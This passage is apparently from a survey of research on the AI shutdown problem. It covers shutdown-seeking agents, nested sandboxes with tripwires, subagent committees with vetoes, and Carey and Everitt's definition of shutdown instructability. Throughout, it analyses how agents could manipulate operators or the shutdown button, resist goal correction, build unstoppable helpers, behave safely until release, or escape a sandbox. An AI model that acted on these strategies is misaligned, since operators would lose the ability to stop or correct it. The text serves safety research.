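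Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, grows more confident of survival each time it survives a risk, whatever the true danger. Only its own death could correct the mistake, and it can't learn from that. An AIXI with negative rewards would presumably come to expect shutdown methods to fail after they had failed a few times, even if they still had a fair chance of working.

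They tentatively suggested that negative rewards could make an agent destroy itself once it was able to, before it made itself far more intelligent than people. They added that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to die is a significant design challenge. The theorems establish that the agent will choose death, but they don't cover what else its chosen method destroys.

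### Nothing left to check

The second claimed benefit concerns what an agent does after it succeeds. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an agent whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It maximises expected utility and is never completely certain of anything. After making a million paperclips, it is 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, but it can always raise that probability slightly by making more or checking again. So it keeps using resources until it competes with people for them. They call this entrenchment.

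An agent that has shut down can't entrench, because it no longer acts. An agent whose only goal is shutdown also has less to be unsure about. An agent can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but Goldstein and Robinson, borrowing from Descartes, point out that an agent still thinking about whether it has ceased to exist can be certain that it hasn't.

The remaining danger is that an agent that fears interference might try to disempower people before shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this would be a bad gamble, since people might stop the attempt, and an agent with a reasonable chance of shutting down does better to take it immediately. People who noticed the attempt could also just let the agent shut down. The danger also depends on whether the agent's goal is temporary or permanent shutdown. An agent that wants temporary shutdown might first set up defences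 against anyone who would disable it for good while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think an agent that wants permanent shutdown may have less reason to take such steps.

Forum commenters thought the opposite, because people might switch the agent back on as long as they exist. One commenter imagined an agent that starts a nuclear war so that nobody is left to repair it or supply power. The reply that such a plan is a bad gamble works for an agent that could easily fail, but it hardly applies to one strong enough to expect success. Safety therefore depends on such an agent having reached a shutdown button while it was weaker.

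### Tripwires

The third benefit, which Goldstein and Robinson think is perhaps the largest, is that the agent's goal can serve as a tripwire, a mechanism that halts a system when it crosses some line. Ordinarily somebody has to watch for the crossing, and a capable system may hide it. With the button in the safe, the agent's own goal replaces this monitoring. If a released agent learns to hack, it uses that ability to shut itself down, and its owners discover that it could hack and that their safe was too weak.

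The arrangement could give the agent a reason to acquire the abilities its designers fear. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that the agent has more reason to do so than other agents, since such abilities help with almost any goal. They want designers to make ordinary work the easiest route to shutdown. The forum draft also suggested the conditional goal "shut down if you can", which the agent satisfies either by lacking the dangerous ability or by shutting down. This would remove the incentive to learn hacking, but also the incentive to work, because an agent that can't hack has already satisfied its goal and gains nothing from the promised shutdown.

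The tripwire works only on agents that have the shutdown goal. Goldstein and Robinson concede that an agent with some other goal could recognise a test, behave safely until its release, and then pursue that goal. They also concede that an agent's goals might change later, as people's sometimes do. In either case, the agent may learn to hack without trying to open the safe.

### Misbehaving in order to be switched off

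The main objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that if people control the shutdown button, the agent will try to manipulate them into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson describe this as a dilemma. Either the manipulation hurts people, so the agent isn't safe, or people keep switching the agent off, so it isn't useful.

In a made-up example, the agent's utility is 1 if it ends up off and 0 if it doesn't, so it picks whatever action is most likely to get it shut down. That could be doing the assigned work, producing disturbing pictures until its owners lose patience, or doing serious damage.

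*Illustration: the chance that each course of action ends in shutdown*

| Course of action | Easy task | Hard task | Hard task, with a "slow shutdown" policy for misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Produce disturbing pictures | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Do serious damage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A shutdown-seeking agent completes an easy task, but given a hard one it does serious damage, because it is more likely to be shut down for being dangerous than to finish the task. Several forum commenters raised this problem. One argued that most of the tasks people want from advanced AI, such as automating safety research, are hard ones, where failing catastrophically is far easier than succeeding. The same commenter compared the agent with one that uses extortion to get staples. The staples agent takes a risk when it threatens to blow up a building, since people may respond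 by shutting it down. That is the usual response to such a threat, and it is what a shutdown-seeking agent wants.

Goldstein and Robinson's first reply is slow shutdown, the policy in the last column. When the agent misbehaves, its owners cut its computing power until it is almost off and too weak to cause trouble, but they don't shut it down completely. The 0.1 and 0.5 are the chances that they do so anyway. Under this policy, work scores higher than the disturbing pictures, but serious damage still scores higher than work. For work to score higher than serious damage, the owners would have to stop short of full shutdown more than seven times out of ten, when they would most want to cut the power. On the easy task, the agent would still choose work even if they shut it down completely nine times out of ten. Slow shutdown therefore seems most reliable when the agent is least tempted to misbehave.

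The policy also works only if the agent prefers to be shut down sooner rather than later. An agent that cares only about ending up off loses nothing from a slow shutdown that always finishes. The draft described a different deterrent with two buttons, one for a "happy shutdown" that the agent seeks and one for a "sad shutdown" that it avoids. This would make threats riskier for the agent, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop people from pressing the sad button, which is the original shutdown problem.

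Their second reply is that the design fails safely. If an agent that should draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones, its owners shut it down and build a better environment for the next version. This is convincing for bad drawings, which do little harm, but much less so for serious damage, which happens before the shutdown. In the forum draft, Goldstein and Robinson argued that successful manipulation would not harm people significantly, since its only result would be the agent's shutdown. In the published paper, they drop that argument and hold instead that a decisive objection would have to show that nobody can design effective barriers. They leave open the possibility that this is true for superintelligent agents. That is a high standard for critics to meet. Somebody deciding whether to run such an agent needs evidence that the barriers work, and the lack of a proof that they can't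 is only weak evidence.

The last reply is to use shutdown-seeking agents only in development. Researchers would test their methods on them and, once satisfied, build agents with ordinary goals for public use. This lowers what Goldstein and Robinson call the safety tax, the loss of usefulness that comes with a safety measure and tempts firms to skip it. This reply is the most practical of the three, but it also gives up the most, since the released agents, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, no longer have the tripwire. Those agents would also have the usual reason to avoid shutdown, so a method that had produced well-behaved shutdown-seekers might not make them behave well.

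### Which machine has to stop

Other failures arise if the agent learns the wrong meaning of "shut down". Goldstein and Robinson concede that an agent rewarded for pressing a button may come to care about the button. It would then disconnect the button so that it could press it and keep running. They suggest that negative rewards of the kind Martin and colleagues studied might avoid this, because the agent would be penalised for continuing to run. An agent might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, or decide that the surest way to shut down is to set off a bomb that also kills many people.

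The agent's behavior also depends on what it counts as itself. If it regards splitting into two as a kind of death, it could reach its goal by copying itself, which would leave two agents running. If it regards every copy or similar version as itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to be sure of stopping them all.

A commenter on the forum argued that this question has no factual answer for systems built on language models. The agent might be one run of the model, all current runs, every stored copy of the parameters, or a modified version that it trained itself. Goldstein replied that an agent with human-level general intelligence would need some representation of itself, and that for agents that keep a written record of their experience, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to the record. The commenter answered that such an agent could still keep the same notes elsewhere or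 write a script that went on acting. Perez (2026) raises a similar difficulty in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt machines. When many agents share the work, as some twelve hundred did when they left an OpenAI test environment in July 2026, stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

Helper agents are the hardest case. Suppose people promise to shut an agent down in return for enough paperclips. The agent may build specialised helpers to make them, and its goal doesn't require that the helpers also want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent designing another agent faces the same problems as a human designer. The helper might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one badly, so the first agent has reason to build it safely, and giving it a shutdown goal is a general way to do that.

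The commenter was not persuaded, and asked why the agent should care what a separate AI does. Another commenter described an agent that has to produce a software assistant in return for being shut down. The agent keeps the assistant under control while people inspect it, but after the agent is shut down, the assistant starts trying to escape. The reply is weak on this point because a shutdown-seeker has some reason to make its helpers behave well until it is shut down, since they could interfere, but no interest in what happens afterwards unless its goal also covers the helpers or it fears that they will switch it back on.

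### Shutdown without correction

Goldstein and Robinson accept that their agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. The agent would therefore accept shutdown without being corrigible in the wider sense. Designers could shut it down before editing it, though an agent that wanted permanent shutdown might foresee this and object.

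The design meets the first two of the five requirements from 2015 if the agent really has shutdown as its goal. It deliberately fails the third, which bars the agent from causing the shutdown button to be pressed, and it may or may not meet the fourth. It also fails Thornley's shorter list, which includes the same ban. Thorstad drops the ban with catastrophes in mind, but Goldstein and Robinson's agent always seeks shutdown, even when it is doing good work.

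### A fallback task and two sandboxes

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes up the idea from both earlier papers but changes why the agent works. He gives the agent a primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of being helpful, which it pursues if it fails at the first. He also allows for shutdown as a reward, as in Goldstein and Robinson's version, but his main design doesn't need it. The agent works because it is too weak to escape, so it can stay in service for as long as that remains true. He compares the shutdown goal to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

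The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, or confined computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it, but the agent still needs some channel to the world, such as text messages, and could use that channel to manipulate people.

The designers try to ensure that an agent with any ability they fear can use it to escape the inner sandbox first. To catch unrestricted web access, they set up a public website and tell the agent that a single visit will release it. This may also catch manipulation, because an agent that can manipulate people could probably get someone to visit the website. The designers could also set puzzles about what other people believe and want, as long as solving them is easier than manipulating real people. Each is a tripwire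 that the agent tries to set off. Conitzer concludes that if an agent can manipulate people but still can't escape the inner sandbox, the sandbox was too strong.

This does not cover crude misbehaviour, such as sending abusive messages until the owners shut the agent down, which takes no special ability. The precise wording of the goal may help here. Conitzer worries that an agent told to press the button might find a way to press it and keep running, and that an agent told to shut down might do so by blowing up the world. He therefore considers combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down. If that goal is read literally, the agent doesn't achieve it when its owners shut it down, so it has no reason to provoke them. But it does have a reason to stop them, because it would lose its chance to press the button and to do its secondary task.

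Conitzer himself raises several other problems. The agent might waste its time on escape attempts, though he thinks designers can arrange things so that it soon does better to give up and work. Their success depends on how much more the agent values shutdown than work. If shutdown is worth 100 to the agent and an hour's work is worth 1, another hour of trying makes sense only while the chance of success is above 1%. If shutdown takes absolute priority over work, the agent keeps trying as long as it sees any chance of success. People might also depend on an agent for years and then lose it when it works out how to escape, so he prefers puzzles that an agent solves immediately or never. Finally, an agent might go out into the world to help similar AIs shut down, reasoning that if it does, they will probably help it too. Some theories of rational choice recommend this. To prevent it, Conitzer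 suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down without other AIs' help.

He also sketches a theorem. Describe an AI by a list of scores, one for each of its abilities. For every dangerous list of scores, he assumes that:

- there is a strictly lower list that is already enough to leave the inner sandbox, as is anything above it;
- people will test an AI whose scores lie between the two before they try anything stronger;
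- that AI will leave at once and press the button;
- people will then stop building stronger AIs.

It follows that nobody builds a dangerous AI, because a weaker one would have shut itself down first and ended the programme. The proof is a couple of lines long, and Conitzer offers it mainly to make its assumptions explicit. The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second fails if abilities improve in a sudden jump. The third is that training has given the agent the intended goal. An agent with an older instruction to complete everything it is given might finish its secondary task before shutting down.

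Conitzer doubts that people would behave as the last assumption requires. A company whose agent keeps shutting down can strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each time, the company gets more work out of the agent, but the inner sandbox becomes closer in strength to the outer one, until an agent that can break the inner one can break both. He would settle for a weaker result, that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. Even that is not true in general, since an AI released by accident might turn out to be good for everyone, and the shutdown goal would have prevented that. Any proof would have to assume that people want an AI to shut down whenever its abilities make them uncomfortable.

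## A committee of subagents with vetoes

A shutdown-seeking agent has only one goal, so its designers have to make useful work the way to reach it. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) returns to two goals, one for the task and one for shutting down, but doesn't merge them into a single utility function. Each goal belongs to a separate subagent, an internal part of the agent with its own utility function, and the agent acts only when both subagents agree. It was Wentworth who disputed Holtman's claim about helper agents, in the comments on this post.

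They aim only for an agent that, in the two-move model from 2015, responds to the shutdown button, does not manipulate it, and builds only helper agents that behave the same way, including any helpers those helpers build. They believe this is roughly the combination that Soares and colleagues found hardest to achieve. They take the task utility T and the shutdown utility S as given, though they admit that nobody knows how to write either one.

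### What each subagent will agree to

At each move, both subagents must approve the action. If either vetoes it, the agent takes a default action instead, such as doing nothing. The task subagent maximises

E[T | do(no press), observations]

and the shutdown subagent maximises

E[S | do(press), observations].

The task subagent therefore plans as if the button will stay up whatever anyone does, and the shutdown subagent plans as if it will go down regardless. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both subagents reason very well and can negotiate and make binding contracts, and that the default is not the best possible outcome for either. From these assumptions, they argue informally that the agent behaves as they want.

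The agent obeys the button because the subagents bet against each other. Suppose they would otherwise share control of the second move equally. The task subagent can offer to give up its half if the button is pressed, in return for the other half if it isn't. Since it plans for a world without a press, it expects to give up nothing and gain complete control. The shutdown subagent plans for a world with a press, so it expects the same and accepts. Once they observe the button, the agent's second move serves only S if it was pressed and only T otherwise.

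The vetoes stop the agent from committing itself too early. Its first action must be worth at least as much as the default to both subagents. A helper agent that pursued T and ignored the button would presumably do worse than the default on S, so the shutdown subagent would veto it. The task subagent would likewise veto wrecking the factory in advance to make a later shutdown easier.

The agent doesn't manipulate the button because neither subagent plans as if its actions could affect the button. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident about this than about the rest. They think an incentive to manipulate the button might return if the agent made bets with outsiders who had ordinary beliefs about it.

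### Why the interventions matter

Vetoes alone would not protect the button. Wentworth's earlier post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, describes how an agent that refuses to make a press more or less likely could still manipulate the button. For example, suppose nobody presses the button in 50 of 100 equally likely futures, and the task goes well in 25 of those 50 and badly in the other 25. The agent causes a press in the 25 bad futures and prevents one in 25 of the other 50, where the task then goes well. Half the futures still end in a press, but the task now goes well in every future without one, and the people in charge have lost control of the button. Wentworth suspected that the solution had something to do with causality.

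A commenter on the 2024 post thought both subagents could still gain from manipulation. In the commenter's example, someone has entered the agent in a lottery for paperclips, and winning would make the agent harder to shut down. The commenter then simplified this to three equally likely cases. Somebody presses the button in the first case and nobody does in the second, and both subagents get 0 in each. In the third, the agent controls the button, and the task subagent gets 6 while the shutdown subagent gets −6. The subagents must decide in advance whether the agent will press the button in that case.

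Under ordinary conditioning, the task subagent averages over the cases where the button is not pressed, and the shutdown subagent averages over the cases where it is. If the agent plans to press the button, the task subagent counts only the second case, for an average of 0, and the shutdown subagent counts the first and third, for an average of −3. If the agent plans not to press it, the third case moves to the task subagent's average, which rises to 3, and the shutdown subagent's average rises to 0. Both subagents therefore prefer the plan not to press, and neither vetoes it.

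With interventions, each subagent treats the button as fixed in all three cases, so it counts them all. The task subagent's average is 2 and the shutdown subagent's is −2, whatever the agent plans to do.

*How the two subagents score each plan for the case in which the agent controls the button*

| Calculation | Plan | Task subagent | Shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning | Press | 0 | −3 |
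| Ordinary conditioning | Don't press | 3 | 0 |
| Intervention | Press | 2 | −2 |
| Intervention | Don't press | 2 | −2 |

Wentworth replied that the commenter seemed to be using a standard conditional, and the commenter agreed. The example is a version of managing the news with two beneficiaries, so requiring unanimous consent can't prevent it.

### Nash bargaining without interventions

Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how the subagents reach an agreement. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) tests one well-known method, which chooses the compromise that maximises the product of the two parties' utilities. John Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets a short list of conditions. Two of the conditions are that neither party can do better without the other doing worse, and that changing the scale on which either party measures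 utility doesn't change the compromise.

A.H. measures both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and sets S to 0 if the agent ignores a button press. Disobeying therefore makes the product of the utilities 0, however well the agent does on the task, so it obeys. If nobody presses the button, S has a fixed value.

The agent still has a reason to manipulate the button. Suppose T is 0.8 if the agent keeps working and 0.4 if it halts after the first move, and S is 1 if the agent obeys a press or if nobody presses. The product of T and S is then 0.8 without a press and 0.4 with one, so the average is 0.6 if the two cases are equally likely. If the agent can give up 0.1 of task utility to cut the chance of a press to 10%, its average rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so it blocks the button. If S were only 0.5 in the unpressed case, the two products would match, but only until the agent's prospects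 changed. A.H. recognises this as the difficulty that Soares and colleagues had found with fixed rewards for shutdown.

Wentworth replied that the interventions were the main missing piece, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button. A.H. had already said that the post was not a refutation, and had acknowledged not fully understanding the counterfactual part of the original proposal.

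A.H. also departs from Nash's solution, which multiplies the two parties' expected utilities, each measured from what that party would get if negotiations failed. A.H. instead multiplies the utilities within each outcome and then takes the expectation of the product. This makes the committee a single utility maximiser, so the 2015 argument applies to it. Multiplying the expectations would not be enough on its own, because both can still depend on the chance of a press. If each expectation is calculated under its own intervention, neither depends on that chance, so maximising their product gives the agent no reason to change it. A.H.'s result therefore counts against a committee without interventions, but has little bearing on Nash bargaining in the design Wentworth and Lorell proposed.

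### One subagent for each possible press

For an agent that runs for longer, Wentworth and Lorell add more subagents. One maximises T on the assumption that nobody ever presses the button. For each time step *k*, another maximises

E[S | do(no press before step *k*, press at step *k*)].

If people could press the button at any of five steps, the agent would need six subagents. Each time a step passes without a press, the subagent for that step loses its bet.

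Adding a subagent for each step blocks a loophole. One commenter described a contract to build a helper agent that checks the button once, in the first round, and then serves the winning subagent forever. This is harmless in the two-move model because the button works only once. Over a longer run, the helper would ignore every later press and might eventually destroy the button. The subagents planning for later presses would therefore have reason to veto the contract.

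Wentworth and Lorell want to extend the method to other kinds of instruction, with one subagent for every sequence of instructions people might give. The number of subagents then grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no instructions can come in 1,024 sequences, and if each subagent independently had a 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of passing. A commenter who raised this problem thought the approach plausibly solved the shutdown problem but would not generalise to alignment. Another replied that subagents for neighbouring button-press times would have similar preferences, so adding more of them might do little harm. That defence works for a button but less well for instructions as different as baking a cake and building a power plant.

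### What the committee adds to causal indifference

Tom Everitt, of Carey and Everitt, commented that the proposal seemed closely related to Taylor's causal indifference. The two designs use the same expectations. In Taylor's design, a single agent maximises a weighted sum of them, with weights the designer chooses. Wentworth and Lorell replace the weights with negotiation and set a minimum for each side.

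The minimum matters when designers don't know how large a penalty to write into S. Suppose an unstoppable helper would add 1 on T and lose only 0.5 on S. A causally indifferent agent with equal weights would build it. If the committee's default scores 0 on S, the shutdown subagent would veto the helper, even if the penalty were a thousand times smaller. The veto depends only on whether an action scores worse than the default, so designers don't have to decide how many units of T are worth one unit of S.

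The committee still has to choose among the actions that neither subagent vetoes, and in making that choice it may again resemble Taylor's design. Wentworth expects that, if his earlier argument carries over, the subagents will act together like a single expected utility maximiser. The probability this maximiser assigns to a button press would mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power, not the evidence. It would serve essentially the same function as the weight on S in Taylor's sum.

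A single agent could also apply the minimum without subagents. One commenter suggested that it could reject every action that scores below the default on either expectation, then choose the best remaining action. This would avoid threats between subagents, but the designers would have to pick a rule for choosing among the remaining actions.

Taylor's more serious objection applies to both versions, since the task subagent still has reason to manipulate people who might try something else when the button fails. The shutdown subagent plans only for worlds where the press works, so it has no reason to veto this unless S happens to penalise the manipulation.

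### A default that both subagents want to leave

If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may prefer that and veto everything else. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the shutdown subagent must therefore have something to gain from the agent being active. They also want a default that is acceptable to people. In Soares and colleagues' construction example, safer brakes on the machinery might be worth 2 units of utility to the shutdown subagent, because they would make a later shutdown go better. The subagent would then have a reason to let the agent act.

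A commenter proposed adding an artificial option in which the agent does nothing and the shutdown subagent receives a reward of 1. The task subagent would veto this option if it were offered alone. But as long as work does not harm the shutdown subagent, the two could agree on a lottery that almost always results in work and occasionally in the rewarded inaction, because both prefer it to the default.

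However, the shutdown subagent can also trade away anything it stands to gain. If the brakes raise its utility by 2 and an unstoppable helper lowers it by 1.5, it would rather accept both than have the agent do nothing. The veto guarantees only that the whole package is no worse for the subagent than the default, so it doesn't rule out every harmful helper. Wentworth and Lorell want the task subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that people can see what the agent does when it mostly pursues T. But the more power the task subagent has, the closer it can push the shutdown subagent to the minimum it will accept, and the more likely such packages become.

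Another commenter worried that vetoes would block long-term investment. Suppose doing nothing gains 0 at every step, while investing loses 1 at the first step and gains 10 at each later one. A subagent that is sure of a button press at the second step would expect the loss but none of the gains, so it would veto the investment. Wentworth replied that the subagents have different utility functions, so a loss of 1 on T may not matter to a subagent that cares about S. That reply is correct for this example, but the worry remains for investments that make shutdown go worse while they are under way. For instance, a half-finished building may be harder to leave safely than an empty site, so a subagent expecting an early press could veto starting construction.

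### Losing bets about the button

In the comments, Taylor repeated her objection about bets, which applies to both subagents. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the operator will or won't decide to press the button. An outsider offers to pay the agent 3 if the button contradicts the operator's decision, and to take 2 from it if the two match. The task subagent, planning for an unpressed button, expects a match only if the operator decides against pressing. It therefore values the bet at half of 3 minus half of 2, or 0.5. The shutdown subagent, planning for a pressed button, expects a match only if the operator decides to press, so it also values the bet at 0.5. If both have a use for the money, they accept. In reality, the button matches the operator's decision, and the agent loses 2.

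Wentworth thought this did not necessarily rule out the design, since people should expect corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways. But he had no argument that this particular inefficiency was unavoidable. To fix it, he would first try adding a third subagent that has no preferences about what the agent does and only tries to make money by betting with the other two. It would bet using the original beliefs, without interventions, which should make the agent's overall probabilities sensible. He didn't know whether the third subagent would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

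Another comment made the more basic objection that the 2015 project was meant to avoid making an agent act on false beliefs at all. Soares and colleagues had tried to get the same behaviour from the utility function while keeping the agent's beliefs accurate. Wentworth replied to a similar point that agents following causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about, generally plan with a model that differs in this way from what they believe. That makes the proposal less peculiar, but the agent still loses the money.

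### A button in a vault

Wentworth and Lorell don't try to make the agent maintain its button or protect the people who use it. The agent would have little reason to avoid killing the operators as a side effect of its work. The shutdown subagent wouldn't help. It vetoes dangerous helpers, but it wouldn't veto the removal of the button, because it plans for a press that comes whether or not the button still exists.

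The subagents do care about accurate information. Each has bet all its influence on the button's state and expects to win, so an error in the reading could only hurt it. When a commenter suggested that the agent might interfere with the button's signal, Wentworth replied that it would do so only to make the signal more accurate. He also accepted that the subagents would agree to copy the entire agent onto other machines, but he considered this a feature because the copies would respect the signal too.

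This desire for accuracy could work against the operators. As one commenter pointed out, both subagents would want the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and away from humans, who might cut the wires or block the camera. Neither subagent thinks it needs people to press the button. The agent would then detect the button's state reliably, but nobody could reach the button to press it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that the agent won't manipulate the button covers only actions taken to change the button's state, and the agent would build the vault to read that state accurately.

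Even an accurate reading is useful only if the subagents and the operators agree on what "pressed" means. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to make both subagents use the same definition, how to match it to the operators' definition, and how to keep it stable as the agent learns more about the world. If the subagents used different definitions, both might claim to have won the bet.

### Threats inside the agent

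The vetoes also give the subagents power over each other. One commenter asked what allocating bargaining power could mean when every subagent can stop everything. A subagent could demand an equal share of influence and threaten to veto every action until it got one. In the five-step version, equal shares would leave the task subagent with a sixth of the influence, although only it does the work people want.

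Carrying out such a threat would also hurt the subagent that made it, since the default is not its best outcome either. But it might still make the threat if it expected the others to give in. The commenter suggested several fixes and had doubts about each. Giving subagents different amounts of computing power would make the negotiations chaotic. Vetoes that work only some of the time would weaken the protection against dangerous helpers. Designers could also give the subagents beliefs about one another that made threats seem not worth making, but those beliefs would be hard to get right and might mislead the agent about other systems it met.

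A subagent might also stop negotiating and hack its way out of the arrangement to act on the world by itself, which Wentworth and Lorell list among the problems they don't address. Another commenter thought the subagents would have an incentive to destroy each other before the button's state was known, to get rid of the other's veto, and that the balance might fail if one became much smarter than the other. These are smaller versions of the original problem, since each subagent is a utility maximiser with an obstacle to its goal. The toy model excludes them by assuming that contracts bind, but anyone building the agent would have to find a way to enforce the contracts.

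### Averaging present and future goals

Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the shutdown-seeking proposal, also tried to balance several utility functions, but without giving any of them a veto. His feedback draft, *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, builds on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's theory of choices that change what the chooser wants. Pettigrew proposes that such a chooser maximise a weighted average of its present and future utilities. Goldstein's agent does this when people offer to change its goal, so his proposal covers corrections other than shutdown.

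In his example, an agent has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps its goal, it will make another 500, for a total of 1,000 by both its present and its future utility function. If it accepts a new goal, it will make 500 staples and value each at 10. This second outcome scores 500 by its present utility function and 5,000 by its later one, so the average is 2,750 and the agent accepts the change. An ordinary maximiser would compare 500 with 1,000 and refuse.

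The agent accepts because the new goal is so generous, an approach Goldstein calls sweetening. It also has to trust people to deliver the promised goal. Sweetening tempts the agent to spend its time rewriting its own utility function to give 10 for each paperclip, or manipulating people into doing it.

One of Goldstein's remedies is to give less weight to future goals that assign higher utilities. In the staple example, the agent is indifferent if its present utility function has a weight of 8/9, because 8/9 of 500 plus 1/9 of 5,000 is 1,000. If each staple were worth 100, the weight would have to be 98/99. This comes close to utility indifference, as Goldstein recognises, and has a similar drawback, since the correct weight depends on how much the agent would produce under each goal. An agent weighted this way has no reason to seek or accept the change of goal.

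His other remedy applies the average only to actions that take little effort. Accepting an offer from people is easy, so the agent takes its possible new goal into account, but a campaign of manipulation is hard work, so the agent judges it by its present goal alone and sees no benefit. Goldstein concedes that the agent might still pursue a long series of small, easy manipulations, each slightly raising the chance of a better utility function. He thinks lower weights for generous goals would remove the benefit of these too. When a commenter asked how to measure effort, he suggested measuring the computing power an action uses or counting the basic actions that make it up, and called both ideas sketchy.

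## Human control defined in causal influence diagrams

Holtman, Goldstein and Robinson, and Wentworth and Lorell each propose a kind of agent and then argue that it would accept shutdown. Carey and Everitt instead start by defining what it means for a person to control whether an agent shuts down, and then test existing designs against that definition. The definition concerns only how the agent behaves and how the person fares as a result, so it also applies to agents that don't maximise a utility function.

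They state the definition using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows for causal influence. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can observe at that point. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues had already used these diagrams to work out which parts of its environment an agent has reason to respond to or control.

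### A chatbot and its user

The model of the shutdown problem is a chain:

first decision → H → second decision → S → U

The agent's first decision can influence H, the human's request, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. Its second decision helps determine S, whether the agent shuts down, where S = 0 is a shutdown. S affects U, the human's utility. Here S denotes an event, whereas in the earlier designs it denoted a utility function.

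Carey and Everitt separate the second decision from S because an agent can decide to stop but fail to do so. S = 0 requires that the agent and all its helper agents have stopped, so an agent that has built an unstoppable helper can no longer achieve this. The separation also allows for a human pulling the plug, which makes S = 0 whatever the agent decides. The model contains only one request, so Carey and Everitt treat a longer interaction as a series of such snapshots. They expect an agent that has shut down to be unlikely to resist further correction.

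The main example is a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users enjoy the conversation. While the chatbot runs, U is 1 for a user who enjoys the conversation and −1 for a user who doesn't. Once the chatbot shuts down, U is 0. Users who aren't manipulated ask the chatbot to shut down exactly when they don't enjoy the conversation. If the chatbot manipulates them by shaping the conversation, they ask for the opposite of what they would otherwise have wanted.

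Carey and Everitt compare two policies. Under respect-and-obey, the chatbot doesn't manipulate users and does what they ask. Under manipulate-and-invert, it manipulates every user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so under both policies the chatbot runs for users who enjoy it and stops for those who don't. The table adds the two remaining combinations.

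*Illustration: how users fare under four chatbot policies*

| Policy | User who enjoys it | User who doesn't | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Asks it to continue, it runs: 1 | Asks it to stop, it stops: 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and obey | Asks it to stop, it stops: 0 | Asks it to continue, it runs: −1 | −0.5 |
| Respect and invert | Asks it to continue, it stops: 0 | Asks it to stop, it runs: −1 | −0.5 |
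| Manipulate and invert | Asks it to stop, it runs: 1 | Asks it to continue, it stops: 0 | 0.5 |

Respect-and-obey and manipulate-and-invert have the same average, so a definition of control has to look at more than how well people do.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. The first is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

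If somebody intervened to set the request to "shut down", the agent and all its helpers would certainly stop. The intervention matters because it also covers requests that nobody would make in practice. An agent with no working shutdown routine could avoid ever ignoring an actual request by making sure that people never ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent weakly shutdown instructable if it meets the other two conditions and never ignores a request that people actually make.

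Obedience alone would allow manipulate-and-obey, in which the chatbot follows every instruction after tampering with it. The second condition, vigilance, closes this loophole. Write *i* for the information the human has when making the request. The human is vigilant if

H = 0 whenever E[U | *i*] < E[U | *i*, do(S = 0)].

The left side of the inequality is the human's expected utility given how the agent will actually behave, and the right side is their expected utility if it shut down. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it would be better for them. The agent has to ensure, with probability 1, that the human is vigilant. Manipulate-and-obey fails this requirement because a user who dislikes the chatbot expects −1 if it runs and 0 if it stops, but still asks it to continue.

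A human can be vigilant with no information by always asking for shutdown, but the agent is then useless to them. The more the human knows about what the agent will do, the less often they have to ask for shutdown as a precaution.

An agent can satisfy both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a power grid and runs it badly, which costs people 5 units of utility, but shutting it down would cause a blackout that costs 10. A vigilant human has no need to ask for shutdown, and the agent never disobeys. Caution rules this out:

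E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0.

On average, shutting the agent down must not leave the human below a neutral level of utility. The designers choose that level, and their choice affects which agents meet the requirement. An agent that ran the power grid very well might fail to meet it because people had come to depend on the agent.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof divides the situations the human might face according to whether a shutdown would be better for them than what the agent is going to do. Where it would, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent stops, so the human gets exactly what a shutdown gives. In all other situations, the human does at least as well as under a shutdown, by definition. Averaging over both groups gives

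E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. The proof needs no assumption about what the agent wants or whether the human is rational.

### What a shutdown-instructable agent may still do

Carey and Everitt compare their definition with the informal one from 2015. Obedience covers assisting with shutdown and making sure that helper agents stop too. It also covers keeping the shutdown mechanism in working order, since the request has to lead to S = 0. This includes the rusting button and the cable, which the indifference methods do not address.

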